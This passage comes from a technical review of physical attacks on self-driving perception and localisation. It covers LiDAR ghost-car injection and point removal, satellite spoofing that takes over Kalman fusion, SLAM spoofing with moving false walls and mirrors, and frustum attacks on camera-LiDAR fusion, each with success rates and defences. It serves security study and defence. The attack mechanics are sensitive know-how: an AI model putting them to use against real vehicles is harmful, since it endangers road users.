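Cao and colleagues addressed this problem by running separate searches from starting points spread evenly over the rotations and shifts that would put the ghost in the target area. This is practical because each search varies only a few numbers. An attacker who could alter thousands of pixels independently would have far too many combinations to cover this way.

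The evaluation used 300 scans from a 30-second recording, and an attack succeeded if a ghost appeared two to eight metres ahead. Averaged over traces with 20, 40 and 60 points, the success rate rose from 18.9 per cent with ordinary gradient descent to 43.3 per cent with sampled starting points. With 60 points it reached about 75 per cent. The paper's introduction gives the increase as 30 to around 75 per cent, which probably refers to the 60-point traces alone. The evaluation section reports a 2.65-fold improvement, although its two averages give a factor of 2.3.

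A real attacker would have to prepare the pattern before knowing exactly what the victim's LiDAR will see. To test whether patterns prepared in advance would still work, Cao and colleagues took patterns that had worked on one scan and added them to the next 15 scans, or about 1.5 seconds of data. With 60 points, these patterns still worked more than 75 per cent of the time on average. Only about 75 per cent of attempts had worked on the first scan, so the success rate across all attempts was roughly 56 per cent.

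Only 20 of the 283 points in the earlier ghost were false. The rest were ground reflections, so a rule that rejects any nearby car with fewer than 100 points would not have stopped it. Cao and colleagues suggest removing ground reflections before building the grid, or keeping more information about height. The ghost would then have only its 20 false points, if the network still reported it.

### Sparse cars in impossible places

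*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* examines why a detector can mistake 60 points for a car that should return about 2,000 at that distance. Some real cars return very few points because they are far away or mostly hidden by another vehicle. The researchers suspected that detectors had learned to accept such sparse cars anywhere, even where nothing could explain the missing points.

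In one experiment, the points from 100 partly hidden cars in the KITTI recordings were moved to five to eight metres in front of the LiDAR, with nothing in between. Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN, which works directly on the points, still detected all of them. For 99.5 per cent of the cars, the detector's confidence changed by less than 10 per cent. The same happened with 100 cars originally more than 30 metres away. One pattern that fooled all three detectors had only 38 points across 4.9 degrees, about half a metre wide at six metres.

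The paper attributes this to two features of detectors that are useful in ordinary traffic. First, a detector has to estimate the full size of a car from the part it can see. Its network mainly compares neighbouring points, so the vehicle blocking the view, which may be several metres closer, has little influence on the result. Second, detectors have to recognise cars at any distance, so most designs give little weight to an object's position.

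An attacker can exploit this without searching for a pattern or knowing anything about the network. The study collected 100 sparse patterns from KITTI and generated another 100 from a 3D model of a car, all limited to 200 points within ten degrees to match what its equipment could do. Patterns with more than 60 points created a ghost in over 80 per cent of scans on all three detectors, and the rate levelled off at about 85 per cent. None of the 20 patterns that the 2019 method had optimised for Apollo 5.0 fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN.

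Nearly all of these tests ran on a computer, with only preliminary trials on a real LiDAR. But small placement errors would not have prevented the attack. When the researchers randomly stretched or shrank the patterns, moving the points by about ten centimetres, around 70 per cent still worked.

The weakness was also hard to remove through training. PointPillars and PointRCNN became easier to fool as training made them more accurate. Retraining them on scans with false patterns reduced the attack's success rate from 84 to 70 per cent on PointPillars and from 88 to 80 per cent on PointRCNN, but it made detection of the most heavily hidden real cars more than 10 per cent worse.

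### Checking whether a car blocks the view

A solid car blocks the laser beams that hit it, so a LiDAR should see neither its interior nor the road directly behind it. A ghost made of a few dozen points lets most beams through. The same paper uses this difference in a filter called CARLO, which examines each car after the detector has reported it. One test divides the car's box into small cells and calculates the share that beams have passed through:

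*f* = free cells / all cells in the box

For example, if beams cross 60 of 600 cells before they hit the near side of a real car, *f* is 0.1. If they cross 450 cells of a sparse ghost, *f* is 0.75. This calculation takes about 100 milliseconds per car, so CARLO first uses a quicker measure:

*g* = points behind the box / all points in the direction of the box

A high value again suggests a ghost. Only unclear cases go to the slower test, which brings the average time down to 8.5 milliseconds per car.

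CARLO reduced the average success rate of the attack to 5.5 per cent. At least 99.5 per cent of the objects it rejected were false, and the real cars it rejected were all at least 40 metres away.

The other defence, sequential view fusion, changes the detector. One network first processes the scan from the sensor's viewpoint, where a hidden car appears next to the object hiding it, and estimates how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle. An ordinary 3D detector then uses these estimates together with the points. The attack's average success rate fell to 2.3 per cent, while PointPillars' average precision on moderately difficult cars fell from 76.9 to 74.1.

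*Shadow-Catcher* (2020) checks a detected object's shadow, the area behind it that should be empty. It was 94 per cent accurate at recognising suspicious shadows and 96 per cent accurate at distinguishing ghosts from attempts to make a real object look fake by adding points to its shadow.

These defences have been tested only against attackers who could inject a small number of false points. An attacker who knew how CARLO worked tried to shrink the ghost's box and failed, but the test let this attacker move the false points only as a rigid group. *Shadow-Catcher* remained robust against up to 200 points. On a VLP-16, an attacker can now overwrite nearly every return within the outline of a car. A ghost made this way should hide the road behind it as a real car does, so *f*, *g* and the shadow could all look normal.

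### Making a real object disappear

*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) described the synchronised removal attack mentioned earlier, which moves an object's points inside the sensor's minimum distance. By default, the sensor reports only the strongest echo in each direction, so a strong false echo from within that distance replaces the genuine one. The sensor or the driving software then discards the false echo as a possible stray reflection.

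The attack also worked when the VLP-16 reported two echoes per direction. Turning off the distance filter in the driving software alone would not prevent it, because the sensor has its own filter, which users usually cannot change.

Indoors, the attack reliably removed all points across 45 degrees. A test on KITTI scans measured how much loss a detector can tolerate by cutting out wider and wider wedges. The test used 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles between six and 28 metres away, all normally easy to detect.

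| Detector | Angle needed to hide a pedestrian | Angle needed to hide a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 2° | 6° |
| Apollo 5.0 | 3° | 15° |
| Autoware | 8° | 23° |
| Complete removal of the object's points | 8° | 24° |

PointPillars and Apollo stopped detecting the object well before all its points were gone. Autoware, another open-source driving system, looks more robust partly because of how success was measured. It groups nearby points into clusters without a confidence score, so the researchers counted an attack as successful only when the cluster had no points left.

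They also tested three systems that combine LiDAR with a camera. Frustum-ConvNet uses the camera image to select which part of the point cloud to search, AVOD merges features from both sensors, and Autoware's fusion requires the camera and LiDAR detections to overlap by at least half. The table gives the share of objects each system found.

| Object and removed angle | Frustum-ConvNet | AVOD | Autoware |
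|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, no attack | 73% | 80% | 63% |
| Pedestrian, 4° | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Vehicle, no attack | 72% | 82% | 44% |
| Vehicle, 15° | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| Vehicle, 24° | 6% | 8% | 0% |

The camera still had a clear view of every object, but this did not help Autoware, because its overlap rule requires a LiDAR detection to match the camera detection against. Frustum-ConvNet did somewhat better than the table suggests. Averaged over stricter and looser requirements for the position of the box, it still found 29 per cent of the completely erased vehicles. It apparently detected some of them in the image but put them in the wrong place.

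To see how the vehicle would react, the researchers ran Apollo 5.0 in a driving simulator at up to 32 km/h towards a stationary car or pedestrian at a crossing. They removed every point within a wedge of five or ten degrees. The vehicle accelerated when it should have braked, and it could still crash when the obstacle was missing for only 40 per cent of the journey. Once the obstacle reappears, the vehicle can stop in time only if the remaining distance *d* satisfies

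*d* > *v*² / (2*a*)

where *v* is its speed and *a* its braking deceleration. (The paper prints the inequality the wrong way round.) At 32 km/h and 4 m/s², the vehicle needs about ten metres. The simulation assumed perfect removal, which the outdoor equipment did not achieve.

Physical tests covered only short distances and low speeds. The attack erased a pedestrian walking four metres in front of a parked car. With the LiDAR on a car moving at about 5 km/h, the attack had a 92.7 per cent success rate in removing at least 90 per cent of a traffic cone's points.

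### Defences against removal

CARLO cannot detect a completely erased car, because the detector reports no box for it to examine. It also makes partial removal slightly easier, because a partly erased car can look as sparse as a ghost, which leads CARLO to reject it. With the detection thresholds set to zero, PointPillars lost a vehicle after the removal of 8.8 degrees on average, compared with 8.0 degrees when CARLO was added. *You Can't See Me* did not test sequential view fusion against removal.

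*Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) proposes looking for shadows that no reported object could have cast. According to *You Can't See Me*, this method also requires some of the hidden object's points to remain, so it missed complete removal in all 80 test cases. The researchers adapted it to compare the shadows in the scan with those the reported objects should cast. This version caught 91.2 per cent of attacks but raised a false alarm in 17.5 per cent of normal scans. At ten scans per second, that would be almost two false alarms per second.

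A simpler check flags any horizontal gap wider than one degree that contains no points. It detected all 3,000 simulated attacks and raised a false alarm in 0.02 per cent of about 7,480 normal KITTI scans.

The gap check works only if the wedge is completely empty, though. A 64-beam LiDAR with a spacing of 0.2 degrees takes 320 measurements per degree. If an attack removes 98 per cent of them, about six points remain in each degree, which is enough to fill the gap. High-frequency removal also leaves randomly placed false points, so the check is unlikely to be reliable against it.

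### A ghost car without any points

Missing data can also create a ghost. In *Invisible but Detected* (2025), Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues laid flat mirrored sheets on a road, an attack they call Shadow Hack. The sheets reflect the laser beams away from the sensor, leaving a hole in the point cloud that resembles the shadow behind a car. The detector then reports a car there, although the LiDAR has measured none.

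A detector trained only on point clouds may learn to infer a car from its surroundings, including its LiDAR shadow, because some labelled cars in the training data have few or no LiDAR points. Of the 28,242 labelled cars in the KITTI dataset, 332 have no points and 2,820 have ten or fewer. The people who labelled these cars could see them in the camera images.

In simulation, the attack succeeded every time against several detectors at 11 to 21 metres. On a real road surface, the detector PointPillars detected the ghost in 100 per cent of cases at ten metres and 98 per cent at 15 metres, and SECOND-IoU detected it in 98 per cent at ten metres. Kobayashi and colleagues' own filter, BBValidator, stopped every attack in their tests. They used only detectors trained on KITTI in these experiments and limit their claim to such models.

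Shadow Hack needs no laser and nobody at the roadside during the attack. A laser attacker who can only remove points might also be able to create a ghost object, by removing points from a patch of empty road. Shadow Hack's experiments with mirrored sheets do not test this, but a threat model should not assume that removing points only hides objects.

### Nine newer detectors

Much of this research used detectors that are now several years old. *ATLAS* tests nine detectors published between 2021 and 2026 on recordings from Waymo vehicles. It simulates injection attacks by copying the points of real vehicles into other scenes, 15 to 20 metres ahead, and calculating which points would block others from the sensor's view. For removal attacks, it uses the rates Sato and colleagues measured for their moving-vehicle study, including the chance that an attack fails to start in a given scan.

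The table shows six of the nine detectors. Accuracy is the mean average precision without an attack. The ghosts contain 500 to 1,000 points and stay in one place on the road.

| Detector | Scans combined | Accuracy | Ghosts reported | Vehicles missed, 20° removal | Vehicles missed, 60° removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
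| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

*ATLAS* finds that detectors better at coping with removal tend to accept more ghosts (*R*² = 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship) and links this to accuracy. The table suggests that the number of scans a detector combines may matter at least as much. DSVT is nearly as accurate as MSF-8f but reports far fewer ghosts, and CenterPoint becomes more vulnerable to ghosts when it combines four scans.

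Targeting a wider wedge does not necessarily help the attacker. The measured attack removed every point at 20 degrees but only about 90 per cent at 60 degrees, and PTT still found half of the vehicles from the remaining tenth.

Combining scans offers little protection because the newest scan has the most influence on the result. In a test with a 40-degree wedge, CenterPoint-4f missed the vehicle in about 47 per cent of cases after one attacked scan and about 90 per cent after four. The rate fell to about 15 per cent as soon as a clean scan arrived, even though the other three scans were still false, so an attacker has to keep the attack going.

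A stricter confidence threshold would not filter out all the ghosts either. For most of the detectors, at least a fifth of the ghosts had a confidence above 0.7.

The researchers suspect that a common training technique makes detectors more vulnerable to injection. To give a detector more examples, developers copy cars from one scan and paste them into another, often without removing the points that the pasted cars would hide. The result looks much like an injection attack, except that the pasted cars are labelled as real.

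The evidence for this is indirect. The researchers gave one detector, PHiM, a memory of which parts of the scene it expected to be occupied. Adding the memory reduced the share of vehicles missed with a 60-degree wedge from 87 to 82 per cent, but the detector reported more ghosts in five of six injection tests. The researchers doubt that accumulated errors explain the increase, because the memory works before the detection stage and they confined the attack to one scan. They consider the training data the more likely cause. Training the same detector with and without pasted cars would test this more directly.

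*ATLAS* simulates all its attacks, and its injection tests assume chosen-pattern injection. The results are therefore most relevant to sensors without random timing, and provide little evidence about whether anyone could create these ghosts on the LiDARs Waymo builds.

### Does the attacker still need a weak detector?

Attackers arguably no longer need to exploit the detector. Sato and colleagues reproduced the returns of a whole car on a VLP-16, and detectors detected the ghost car in 80 to 100 per cent of scenes when the sensor had no protections. *ATLAS* cites false detection rates of 51 to 98 per cent for *PLA-LiDAR*, which replays recorded objects. Removing all of an object's points is even simpler, because the detector has none left to interpret.

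The lower success rates in *ATLAS*, at most 54 per cent, seem to contradict this. Some of the difference probably comes from how the studies define success. Sato and colleagues accepted any overlap between the reported object and the intended ghost, whereas *ATLAS* requires 70 per cent overlap. A vehicle might well brake for a ghost that is half a metre out of place, so the stricter rule could understate the danger of injection. It could overstate the danger of removal, because a real car detected with a badly fitting box counts as missed.

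Attackers cannot always control thousands of points. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* notes that erasing a whole region requires a large spoofing area and can overheat the equipment, while attacks on individual points are more efficient. Some sensors reject most false echoes. Whether the few that get through produce a ghost depends largely on how readily the detector accepts objects made up of few points.

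Patterns optimised for one network, as in the 2019 attack, have probably lost most of their value. They require false points to appear close to their calculated positions, which random timing prevents. On a VLP-16, where an attacker can still place points fairly accurately, copying the points of a whole car is simpler.

Detectors still have broader weaknesses, such as accepting a few scattered points as a car or relying too heavily on the latest scan, and an attacker can benefit from these without knowing they exist. A threat model can therefore assume the attacker has no access to the perception model without making the attacker much less dangerous. The threat model still has to specify the detector and its training data, because the same kind of ghost attack succeeded 32 per cent of the time against CenterPoint and 54 per cent against MSF-8f.

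## How false position estimates arise and move a vehicle out of its lane

A vehicle can detect every car and pedestrian around it correctly and still drive off the road because it is wrong about its own position. Suppose the localisation software places a car half a metre to the right of the lane centre when it is actually in the middle. The control software steers half a metre to the left to correct this, so the car ends up half a metre off centre on the other side. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, point out that in designs like Apollo's the perception module only looks for obstacles, so it does not check whether the car is still in its lane. (A wrong position can also distort predictions about other vehicles, which the next section covers.)

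### Satellite signals that take over gradually

Satellite spoofing means sending false navigation signals to a receiver so that it computes a false position. Shen and colleagues explain that civilian GPS cannot authenticate its signals, so a receiver can lock onto a false signal that is stronger than the genuine one. They cite an investigation that counted 9,883 spoofing incidents in Russia since 2016, affecting the systems of 1,311 civilian ships.

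A crude attack makes the reported position jump, which software can easily detect. In a gradual attack, the false signals at first match the genuine ones, so the reported position does not jump when the receiver switches to them. The attacker then shifts the reported position away from the true one a little at a time.

Before 2020, researchers generally believed that satellite spoofing would fail in practice against self-driving cars, because these cars fuse satellite positions with inertial data and LiDAR positions.

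### How much weight a false position gets

A Kalman filter is the usual tool for this kind of fusion. Shen and colleagues found it in 14 of 18 papers from leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019. The filter predicts the vehicle's position from its last estimate and the inertial data, then corrects the prediction whenever a satellite or LiDAR position arrives.

In one dimension, let *x* be the predicted distance from the lane centre and *z* the measured one. *P* and *R* are their variances, the squares of their standard deviations, which express how uncertain each value is. The correction is then

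*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

*x*(new) = *x* + *K* × (*z* − *x*)

*P*(new) = (1 − *K*) × *P*

The weight *K* lies between zero and one. It is large when the filter's prediction is uncertain or the measurement is reported as precise.

Suppose the filter predicts that the car is in the middle of its lane, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, so *P* is 0.01. A false satellite position puts the car 0.4 metres to the right, with a stated standard deviation of 0.2 metres, so *R* is 0.04. The weight is 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2, and the new estimate is 0.08 metres to the right. The variance falls to 0.008, so the filter's stated uncertainty has fallen although its estimate is less accurate.

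Most filters also reject implausible measurements. A common test accepts a measurement only if

(*z* − *x*)² / (*P* + *R*) ≤ 3.841

In the example the left side is 3.2, so the false position passes. The largest offset that would pass is about 0.44 metres.

The next table compares this case with one in which the filter and the LiDAR are less certain. Both cases use the largest offset that passes the test, followed by five correct LiDAR positions, because Apollo receives five of these for every satellite position.

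| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the prediction | 0.1 m | 0.4 m |
| Standard deviation of the satellite position | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Standard deviation of each LiDAR position | 0.05 m | 0.8 m |
| Weight of the satellite position | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Largest offset that passes the test | 0.44 m | 0.88 m |
| Error after the false satellite position | 0.09 m | 0.70 m |
| Error left after five LiDAR positions | 0.005 m | 0.56 m |

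Uncertainty helps the attacker here because the filter gives the false position four times the weight and accepts twice the offset, making the error eight times as large. The LiDAR then removes only a fifth of that error.

If the filter is just as uncertain when the next false position arrives, the attacker can add to the remaining 0.56 metres of error. The third false position brings the error to 1.7 metres. The LiDAR's positions are still correct, but they are now more than 1.6 metres from the estimate, so they fail the plausibility test and the filter discards them. From then on, nothing corrects the satellite data. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. A real filter also estimates velocity, so a false shift can carry over into later predictions and make the error grow faster than in this example.

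### From position error to lane departure

How much error a car can tolerate depends on the width of the road. Let *L* be the lane width, *C* the car's width including its mirrors, and *S* the shoulder width. A car that starts in the middle of its lane touches the lane line after moving sideways by (*L* − *C*) / 2. It has left the road after (*L* − *C*) / 2 + *S*, and it is completely in the next lane after (*L* + *C*) / 2.

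Shen and colleagues used a car 2.11 metres wide, lanes of 2.7 and 3.6 metres, and shoulders of 0.6 and 1.2 metres.

| Consequence | Local road | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Touches the lane line | 0.295 m | 0.745 m |
| Leaves the road | 0.895 m | 1.945 m |
| Is completely in the next lane | 2.405 m | 2.855 m |

Their local road is narrow. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, the same car would touch the line after about 0.7 metres.

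All these distances are sideways. On a straight road, an error along the direction of travel does not take the car out of its lane, though it could make the car turn too early or too late at a junction. Studies of LiDAR localisation usually report an error that combines all directions over a whole route, so their results are not directly comparable with the table.

### FusionRipper

Shen and colleagues attacked Apollo's fusion software, whose normal error is about five centimetres. Their attacker follows the victim in another car, controls the position that the victim's satellite receiver reports, and can measure the victim's true position. The attacker does not interfere with the LiDAR or the inertial sensors and cannot see the fusion filter's internal values.

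The researchers first searched for the largest error that ten false positions, one per second, could cause. In an artificial recording without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 7.6 centimetres. In a real four-minute recording from Sunnyvale, fusion kept the error below the 0.895 metres needed to leave a local road in 76 per cent of the ten-second windows, but the error exceeded two metres in 14 per cent. The take-over effect was strongly associated with high uncertainty in the filter and in the LiDAR's position estimate. Rain, fog and an outdated map make LiDAR matching worse, so a threat model should count them as conditions that may help a satellite spoofer.

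An attacker in another car cannot observe these uncertainties directly. Shen and colleagues' FusionRipper attack begins with a constant false shift while the attacker watches how the victim drives. If the victim drifts towards a lane line, its filter is probably giving the satellite data a lot of weight, so the attacker increases the shift exponentially.

The researchers replayed six recordings, the one from Sunnyvale and five from the KAIST Complex Urban dataset in South Korea. The Korean recordings lacked the map that Apollo's LiDAR matching needs, so the researchers supplied the true positions instead, with a fixed, typical uncertainty. They argue that this makes the attack harder because the LiDAR positions are never wrong. But it also removes any moments when the LiDAR's uncertainty would have been unusually low, so the recordings may not be quite the worst case for the attacker.

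An attack counted as successful if the estimated position moved sideways by more than the distance needed to leave the road or enter the opposite lane. The success rate is the share of possible starting times from which an attack succeeded. For attacks lasting up to two minutes, the rate was at least 97 per cent in every recording for leaving the road and at least 91 per cent for entering the opposite lane. Successful attacks took less than 30 seconds on average. On the Sunnyvale recording, randomly chosen false positions succeeded only 3.7 and 0.2 per cent of the time, respectively.

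These are the best results from a search over many attack settings, and the best settings were different for each of the six recordings. When the researchers chose settings using other recordings from the same vehicle, success averaged 84 and 81 per cent, which is probably closer to what a real attacker could expect.

This test was open-loop because recorded data do not change when the car steers. Shen and colleagues therefore calculated how Apollo's steering would alter the Sunnyvale data, and the attack still succeeded 97.0 and 93.9 per cent of the time. In a driving simulator running the complete Apollo system, the car hit a road barrier or a stop sign in the two scenarios tested.

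The researchers did not attack a real self-driving car, because of the cost and the legal restrictions on satellite spoofing. Apollo's was also the only production-grade filter they could obtain. FusionRipper also worked on two other filters, but these had errors of 1.2 and 1.9 metres without an attack, and even random false positions took the vehicle off the road more than 95 per cent of the time.

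Shen's team reported the weakness to 29 companies. According to Synced (2021), 17 had started to investigate and one was working on a fix. The team's results cover software from 2020 or earlier, and robotaxi companies do not publish their software. *The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines how the victim's motion, such as cruising, pulling away or turning, affects satellite spoofing.

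### How a LiDAR locates the vehicle

A LiDAR can track a vehicle's position by scan matching, which lines up each new scan with an earlier scan or a map. For every point *p*ᵢ in the new scan, the software finds the nearest point *q*ᵢ in the old one. Ignoring rotation, it then looks for the shift *t* that minimises

Σ ‖*p*ᵢ + *t* − *q*ᵢ‖²

The best shift is the average of the differences *q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ. The software discards pairs whose points are too far apart, since they probably belong to different objects, and repeats the process until the scans fit.

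Suppose a car moves forward by one metre between two scans. If 900 genuine pairs indicate one metre and 100 false pairs indicate half a metre, the average is 0.95 metres, an error of five centimetres. At ten scans per second, this error adds up to half a metre every second. False pairs shift every estimate the same way when they agree with one another, but largely cancel out when they point in random directions.

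Errors accumulate less when the software matches each scan to a map prepared in advance, as Apollo does. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) instead builds the map during the drive, so a false point can enter the map and affect later position estimates. The LiDAR experiments described next all targeted SLAM.

### Random points from behind

Fukunaga and Sugawara (2024), in *Random Spoofing Attack against LiDAR-Based Scan Matching SLAM*, asked whether an attacker who cannot control the pattern of false points can still mislead SLAM. They fired at a VLP-16 without synchronisation and counted the false points per scan at distances from five to 40 metres. The number followed

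*N*(*r*) = 66.7 × exp(−0.063 × *r*)

where *r* is the distance in metres. This gives about 49 points at five metres and five at 40 metres, far fewer than the thousands that Sato and colleagues injected with stronger equipment.

The rest of the study simulated a car driving through a city at 40 km/h and locating itself by LiDAR alone. The false points came from behind the car, outside the area its object detector covered. They mainly distorted the height of the map. Buildings on both sides fix the horizontal position well, but height is harder to fix because there are few points in the sky and pre-processing removes many of those on the road. Depending on how long the attack lasted, a five-degree downhill slope became flat or uphill in the map.

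After an attack lasting only five metres of driving, the estimated position gradually drifted to the right, and roughly 130 metres further on it was off by five metres. The planned path also turned by three degrees, enough to take the car into the opposite lane after another 35 metres. The study covered only one scene, and its planner did not use lane markings.

According to *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025), random spoofing cannot cause major horizontal errors. That agrees with the maps in the 2024 study but not with the five-metre drift. Random spoofing might also work on newer LiDARs, but Fukunaga and Sugawara measured it only on the VLP-16.

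### A false wall that moves

D-SLAMSpoof, published in March 2026, uses chosen-pattern injection instead. According to Nagata and colleagues, earlier attacks on LiDAR localisation mostly worked in places with few distinctive structures, because buildings and walls elsewhere provide many genuine pairs. Those attacks added a curved wall at a fixed distance, and the resulting errors pointed in several directions and partly cancelled out.

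D-SLAMSpoof uses flat or corner-shaped walls, so more of the errors point the same way. It also moves the false wall towards and away from the vehicle, because a stationary wall produces only a small error. If the wall jumps too far between scans, the software discards the resulting pairs.

In simulations based on campus recordings, the researchers placed the attacker at 100 locations along each of three routes and tested three SLAM programs. An attack counted as successful if it caused an error of at least three metres. The average success rate was 87.2 per cent, compared with 22.8 per cent for the stationary wall. Two of the programs also use inertial data, but this was not enough to protect them.

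The physical test took place indoors, with a VLP-16 and an inertial sensor on a rig resembling a mobile robot. The success rate was close to 100 per cent for all three programs, but this figure comes from processing each recording 100 times with different random starting values, not from 100 separate physical attacks. According to the paper, random timing or pulse fingerprinting may also prevent the attack. The test therefore shows that an attacker can mislead a robot that uses an older LiDAR, but it provides little evidence about a car on a road.

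### A mirror beside the route

A mirror avoids these protections because it reflects the LiDAR's own pulses, which carry the correct timing and fingerprint. The sensor assumes that light travels in a straight line, so a wall three metres in front of the mirror appears three metres behind it. If the mirror turns by an angle *α*, a reflected point at distance *r* moves by

2 × *r* × sin *α*

At ten metres, turning the mirror by one degree moves the false point by 35 centimetres. *MirrorDrift* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) used this effect to create false points that move independently of the vehicle. The attacker knows the route in advance but not the LiDAR model or the localisation software.

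In simulation, a well-placed mirror increased the average position error of three SLAM programs from 0.06–0.21 metres to 2.3–3.3 metres. Nearly all of the increase came from the reflected points. When the mirror only blocked the view, the error stayed below 0.25 metres.

For the physical test, Nagata and colleagues mounted a Hesai AT128, a car LiDAR with pulse fingerprinting, on an electric wheelchair and drove it along an outdoor course past a full-length mirror. They turned the mirror by hand because wind made their motorised version unreliable. The average errors were 3.46, 4.77 and 6.03 metres for the three programs. They believe this is the first attack on SLAM to work against a production LiDAR with pulse fingerprinting.

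An error of this size would take a car out of its lane if most of it were sideways and the car followed the false position. But the test used a wheelchair, which is slower than a car in traffic and carries its sensor at a different height. The mirror also has to be close to the route, because in simulation most of the advantage of careful placement disappeared beyond three metres. This limits the attack mainly to narrow roads and paths. The researchers recorded the wheelchair's true path with precise satellite positioning, but the SLAM programs did not use that data, so the test does not show whether fusing it with the SLAM estimates would have corrected the error.

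### Comparing sources instead of averaging them

A Kalman filter that combines a false position with a correct one may still produce a false result, so a defence also needs to check whether the sources agree. The defence published with D-SLAMSpoof, called ISD-SLAM, compares the direction and speed that the LiDAR reports with those from inertial sensors, which false laser echoes cannot affect. It combines the two differences in a score:

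*D* = *w*₁ × *E*(direction) + *w*₂ × *E*(speed)

The *w* values are weights. If *D* exceeds a threshold, the software discards the LiDAR position, continues with inertial data alone, and restarts SLAM when the attack ends.

In simulation, the defence detected 97 per cent of the errors caused by attacks, and 96 per cent of its alarms were correct. The researchers tuned the weights on one course and tested them on others, but they say choosing weights for an unknown route remains difficult. They did not test the defence physically.

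Inertial data can replace the LiDAR only briefly. Fukunaga and Sugawara cite an error of about two metres after 30 seconds even for a highly accurate inertial sensor. If the error grows with the square of time, as it does when the measured acceleration is off by a constant amount, it reaches 0.3 metres after about 12 seconds. Twelve seconds may be long enough to stop, but not to keep driving through a long attack. Data from the wheels can slow this drift.

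Other checks are specific to the attack. Fukunaga and Sugawara suggest anomaly detection that also covers the area behind the car, and a tilt sensor, which would show that the road does not slope as the false map indicates. Nagata and colleagues recommend additional LiDARs, satellite positioning and wheel data against mirrors. Software that filters out reflections already exists, but it usually assumes that the mirror stays still.

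Shen and colleagues noted in 2020 that a more advanced satellite spoofer could evade signal checks, such as monitoring the signal's strength or the direction it comes from. Authenticated signals would prevent forgery, but an attacker could still record and replay genuine ones. As a more immediate measure, Shen and colleagues recommended comparing the estimated position with the lane lines in the camera image. This check would have to allow for worn markings and intentional lane changes, and an attacker could also target the camera.

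Even a perfect alarm would leave the car without a reliable position. The car could not complete its route and might not be able to find the shoulder safely, so it might have to stop in a highway lane.

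## Whether an error survives fusion, tracking and prediction

An attacker who adds a ghost car to the LiDAR data leaves the camera image unchanged, so a vehicle that compares the two sensors could detect the mismatch. If the ghost passes this check, the tracking software still has to confirm it over several frames before the prediction software forecasts its path. Each of these stages can stop an error, pass it on or make it larger.

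Researchers have seldom tested whether the errors their attacks cause survive fusion, tracking and prediction. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on object detection or localisation and found that only four had been tried against sensor fusion.

### Which sensor decides

Late fusion compares the object lists produced by each sensor's detector, often using fixed rules. A strict rule accepts an object only if both the camera and the LiDAR detect it, and a lenient rule accepts it if either one does. Suppose an attack fools the LiDAR detector 90 per cent of the time and the camera detector independently makes a mistake 5 per cent of the time.

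| Rule | A ghost gets through | A real object stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must detect the object | 4.5% | 90.5% |
| One sensor is enough | 90.5% | 4.5% |

Under the strict rule, a ghost is accepted only if the attack works and the camera also errs, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. A real object stays hidden unless the attack fails and the camera is right, so the probability that it stays hidden is 1 − 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.905. Under the lenient rule, the two probabilities are swapped. Autoware's overlap requirement, described earlier, is a strict rule. Other rules give one sensor priority, so an attacker who controls that sensor can dominate the result.

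Early and mid-level fusion usually have no such written rule, because a neural network learns how to combine the data. A very simplified version would be

*s* = *w*(LiDAR) × *s*(LiDAR) + *w*(camera) × *s*(camera)

where each *s* is a score for the presence of an object and each *w* is a weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a ghost that scores 0.9 in the LiDAR data and 0.1 in the image gets 0.74 overall, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5. Real networks combine thousands of values, and a sensor's influence varies from scene to scene, but one sensor can still outweigh the other.

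Several studies from before 2025 found that attacking either the LiDAR or the camera alone can cause errors in a fusion model. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, hid a car from a fusion model by adding a limited number of LiDAR points above it, without changing the image. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, changed only the image and could make a fusion model miss objects or report false ones. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) also attacked fusion models through the camera, although these models generally get more of their accuracy from LiDAR.

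Newer models have not clearly solved the problem, since LoGoNet's camera did not save it from the 20-degree removal attack in *ATLAS*.

### Placing false points where the camera sees a car

Camera-LiDAR fusion stops many attacks that target only the LiDAR. In 2021, *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* tested this by adding ghost cars to KITTI LiDAR scans. Three fusion models, Frustum-ConvNet, Frustum-PointNet and AVOD, generally detected the ghost in fewer than five per cent of cases. A fourth, EPNet, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even without an attack.

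Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, who ran these tests, then placed the false points in the direction of a real car. A camera cannot measure distance directly, so it provides little evidence against points that are in the right direction but at the wrong distance. If a point is *X* metres to the side, *Y* metres up and *Z* metres ahead of the camera, it appears in the image at

*u* = *F* × *X* / *Z* and *v* = *F* × *Y* / *Z*

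where *F* is the focal length in pixels. Doubling *X*, *Y* and *Z* leaves *u* and *v* unchanged, so every point along the same line of sight lands on the same pixel. The researchers called their method the frustum attack, because the false points only have to lie within the target car's frustum.

For example, with *F* = 1,000, a car 1.8 metres wide and 25 metres away spans 72 pixels. At 32 metres, the frustum is 2.3 metres wide, and any false points within it fall on the same 72 pixels. A fusion model can therefore match them with the car in the image.

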